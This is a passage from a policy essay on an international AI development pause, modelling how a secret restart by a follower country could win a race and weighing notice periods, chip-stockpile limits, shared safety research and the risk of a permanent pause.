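The last row is hard to believe, since the world might not be able to build or power a thousand times as many chips. But even a three-year pause would shorten a year and a half of development to less than four months. A two-month safety test would then take up more than half of the development period, instead of one-ninth.

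The calculation leaves out new ideas, which could shorten the time further. Researchers limited to small experiments during the pause would have a backlog of methods to try on large clusters, and some would work.

The leader might also restart with a smaller advantage. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up America's technological lead. Even if the follower learned nothing during the pause, faster research afterwards would let it close the same gap sooner. If research speed doubled every year, it would be about 5.7 times as fast after 30 months, and a lead worth six months at the old pace would be worth about 32 days.

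### A pause that collapses in its third year

Suppose two countries pause when, at their current pace of research, the leader is 18 months from superintelligence and the follower is 24 months away. The politics and these distances are invented. The countries have equal numbers of chips, which double every six months. To keep the arithmetic simple, both countries do research at a constant 5.7 times their old pace once they restart.

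1. In month 26, after a quarrel over Taiwan, the follower sends the inspectors home but promises to keep the limits. Russia made a similar promise when it suspended New START.
2. Over the next four months, neither country can tell what the other is doing. The leader's government holds its companies back because it has no proof of cheating. Officials in the follower's government suspect the leader has already restarted.
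3. In month 30, the follower secretly restarts with 32 times as many chips as it had when it stopped. It reaches the leader's old level in about a month.
4. In month 32, the leader's intelligence agencies report unusual activity. The government spends another month confirming it and moving chips from customers back to research.
5. The leader restarts in month 33. By then the follower has done 17 of its 24 months' work and has 7 left, while the leader still has all 18 to do.
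6. The follower builds superintelligence early in month 34. The leader would have needed until early in month 36.

The leader lost because it restarted three months after the follower, when its advantage was worth only 32 days. If neither country had added chips during the pause, the leader would have finished first despite the same delay, in month 51, and the follower would have finished in month 54.

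The result also depends on the follower being as good as the leader at doing its own research. In Gan's calibration the follower mostly copies, and his equations imply that a leader restarting in month 33 would finish about four months later, well ahead of the follower. The countries in the example are closer to equal, as they might be after a long pause that let the follower catch up in chips and skills.

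### Making a restart safer

A joint restart would remove the follower's secret head start. If both countries in the example had restarted together in month 30, the leader would have finished first, but by only about a month, so both would still have had reason to rush. A safer agreement would also limit the pace after the restart. Finke suggests raising the permitted training compute in steps, each with its own condition. Under Plan A, both countries would raise a common ceiling on AI abilities together. Inspectors would have to stay throughout, because a country that exceeded an early limit could gain a lead quickly.

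A notice period helps only if its length suits the speed of the race. Finke recommends four months for a country that leaves because of extraordinary events. He imagines an outsider that has the chips but still has to build a data centre, which has taken at least four months so far. But in the example, the data centres already exist and the whole race takes the follower 4.2 months. A country that waited out its notice against such a rival would lose nearly all the time it had.

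Limits on stockpiled chips would slow the restart. *AI breakout time* models these limits on the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. If the rule in the example required both countries to stay at least a year from superintelligence, research could restart at no more than 1.5 times the old pace. Since research speed rises with the square root of compute, that allows 2.25 times the original number of chips, which the countries would reach after seven months of ordinary growth. With this limit, the leader would win by a month even after its three-month delay.

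Better algorithms would require a tighter limit. If they tripled what each chip could do in a year, the countries would have to cut their chip stocks to three quarters of the original number to stay a year away. *We need a hardware moratorium now* proposes stopping the hardware supply chain instead, because a chip factory is harder to hide than a data centre. That would be a more dependable check, but it would seriously undermine Plan A, which relies on growing computing power to make everyone richer during the slowdown.

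Sharing safety research would help even if these measures failed. In Gan's model, 30 months of research at the leader's normal rate reduces the hazard at each later level of ability to about 8 percent of what it would have been. The follower learns half as fast, so its own research only reduces the hazard to 27 percent. The follower wins in the example, so the world faces the higher hazard unless the leader has already shared what it learned. Governments would have to withhold results that also make AI more capable, and these won't always be easy to identify.

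### Objections to a long pause

A long pause could entrench the companies and officials who control permitted AI. They would have years to profit from it, and some might resist a restart even after it became safe. Critics also worry that an international body strong enough to stop AI everywhere could become a tyranny that nobody could remove. Scher and colleagues think the present course carries more of that risk, and Plan A would spread permitted AI among several companies and countries. An expiry date is another safeguard, because the people who benefit from the restrictions would have to ask for an extension. But it also makes a premature restart more likely.

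Safety research could also stagnate if researchers had only old models to study. In the calibration, Gan assumes that safety knowledge grows at the same monthly rate however long the models stay frozen. Under that assumption, three years of research cuts later hazards to 4.5 percent of their original level. If researchers instead learned half as much each year as the year before, the hazards would fall only to 16 percent, and further years of research would lower them only slightly more.

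Supporters can reply that researchers still understand present models poorly and have years of work left on them. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the most promising alignment work was theoretical and would need almost no compute for decades. Plan A answers the objection by allowing stronger models before the pause begins. Neither reply shows that methods developed on weaker AI will work on superintelligence. The parties would learn more about whether they do by restarting in small steps and stopping whenever a method failed.

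The pause might also become permanent. In the online dialogue *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra, a pseudonymous contributor to Anima Labs, argues that politics would make lifting it virtually impossible, but also doubts that any ban on training could last more than three or four years without somebody cheating. Both could be true if the law stayed in force and honest developers obeyed it while others worked in secret.

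Some past moratoriums were temporary, and others have lasted. Biologists halted some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and resumed after agreeing on safety guidelines the next year. The US government stopped funding certain risky virus experiments in 2014 and lifted the halt in 2017. The International Whaling Commission set commercial catch limits at zero from the mid-1980s and promised a review by 1990, but the limits are still zero. Norway never accepted them, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial hunting.

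The biologists mostly wanted to do the experiments once they were safe, whereas many opponents of whaling thought whaling was wrong even when whale numbers recovered. An AI pause would probably attract both kinds of supporter. Scher and colleagues point out that people might back a halt because they worry about unemployment or war, even if they don't fear misaligned AI. Their support would make the pause easier to start, but proof that alignment works wouldn't resolve their concerns.

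Some people would accept a permanent ban on certain kinds of AI, and others want to leave that question open. *What happens after we stop AI* proposes an indefinite pause in which the public learns more about AI and then decides whether to restart. This would give people outside the AI labs a say, but it leaves governments without an agreed test for ending the pause. If governments had let chips accumulate in the meantime, a country that withdrew could restart the race before the public had decided.
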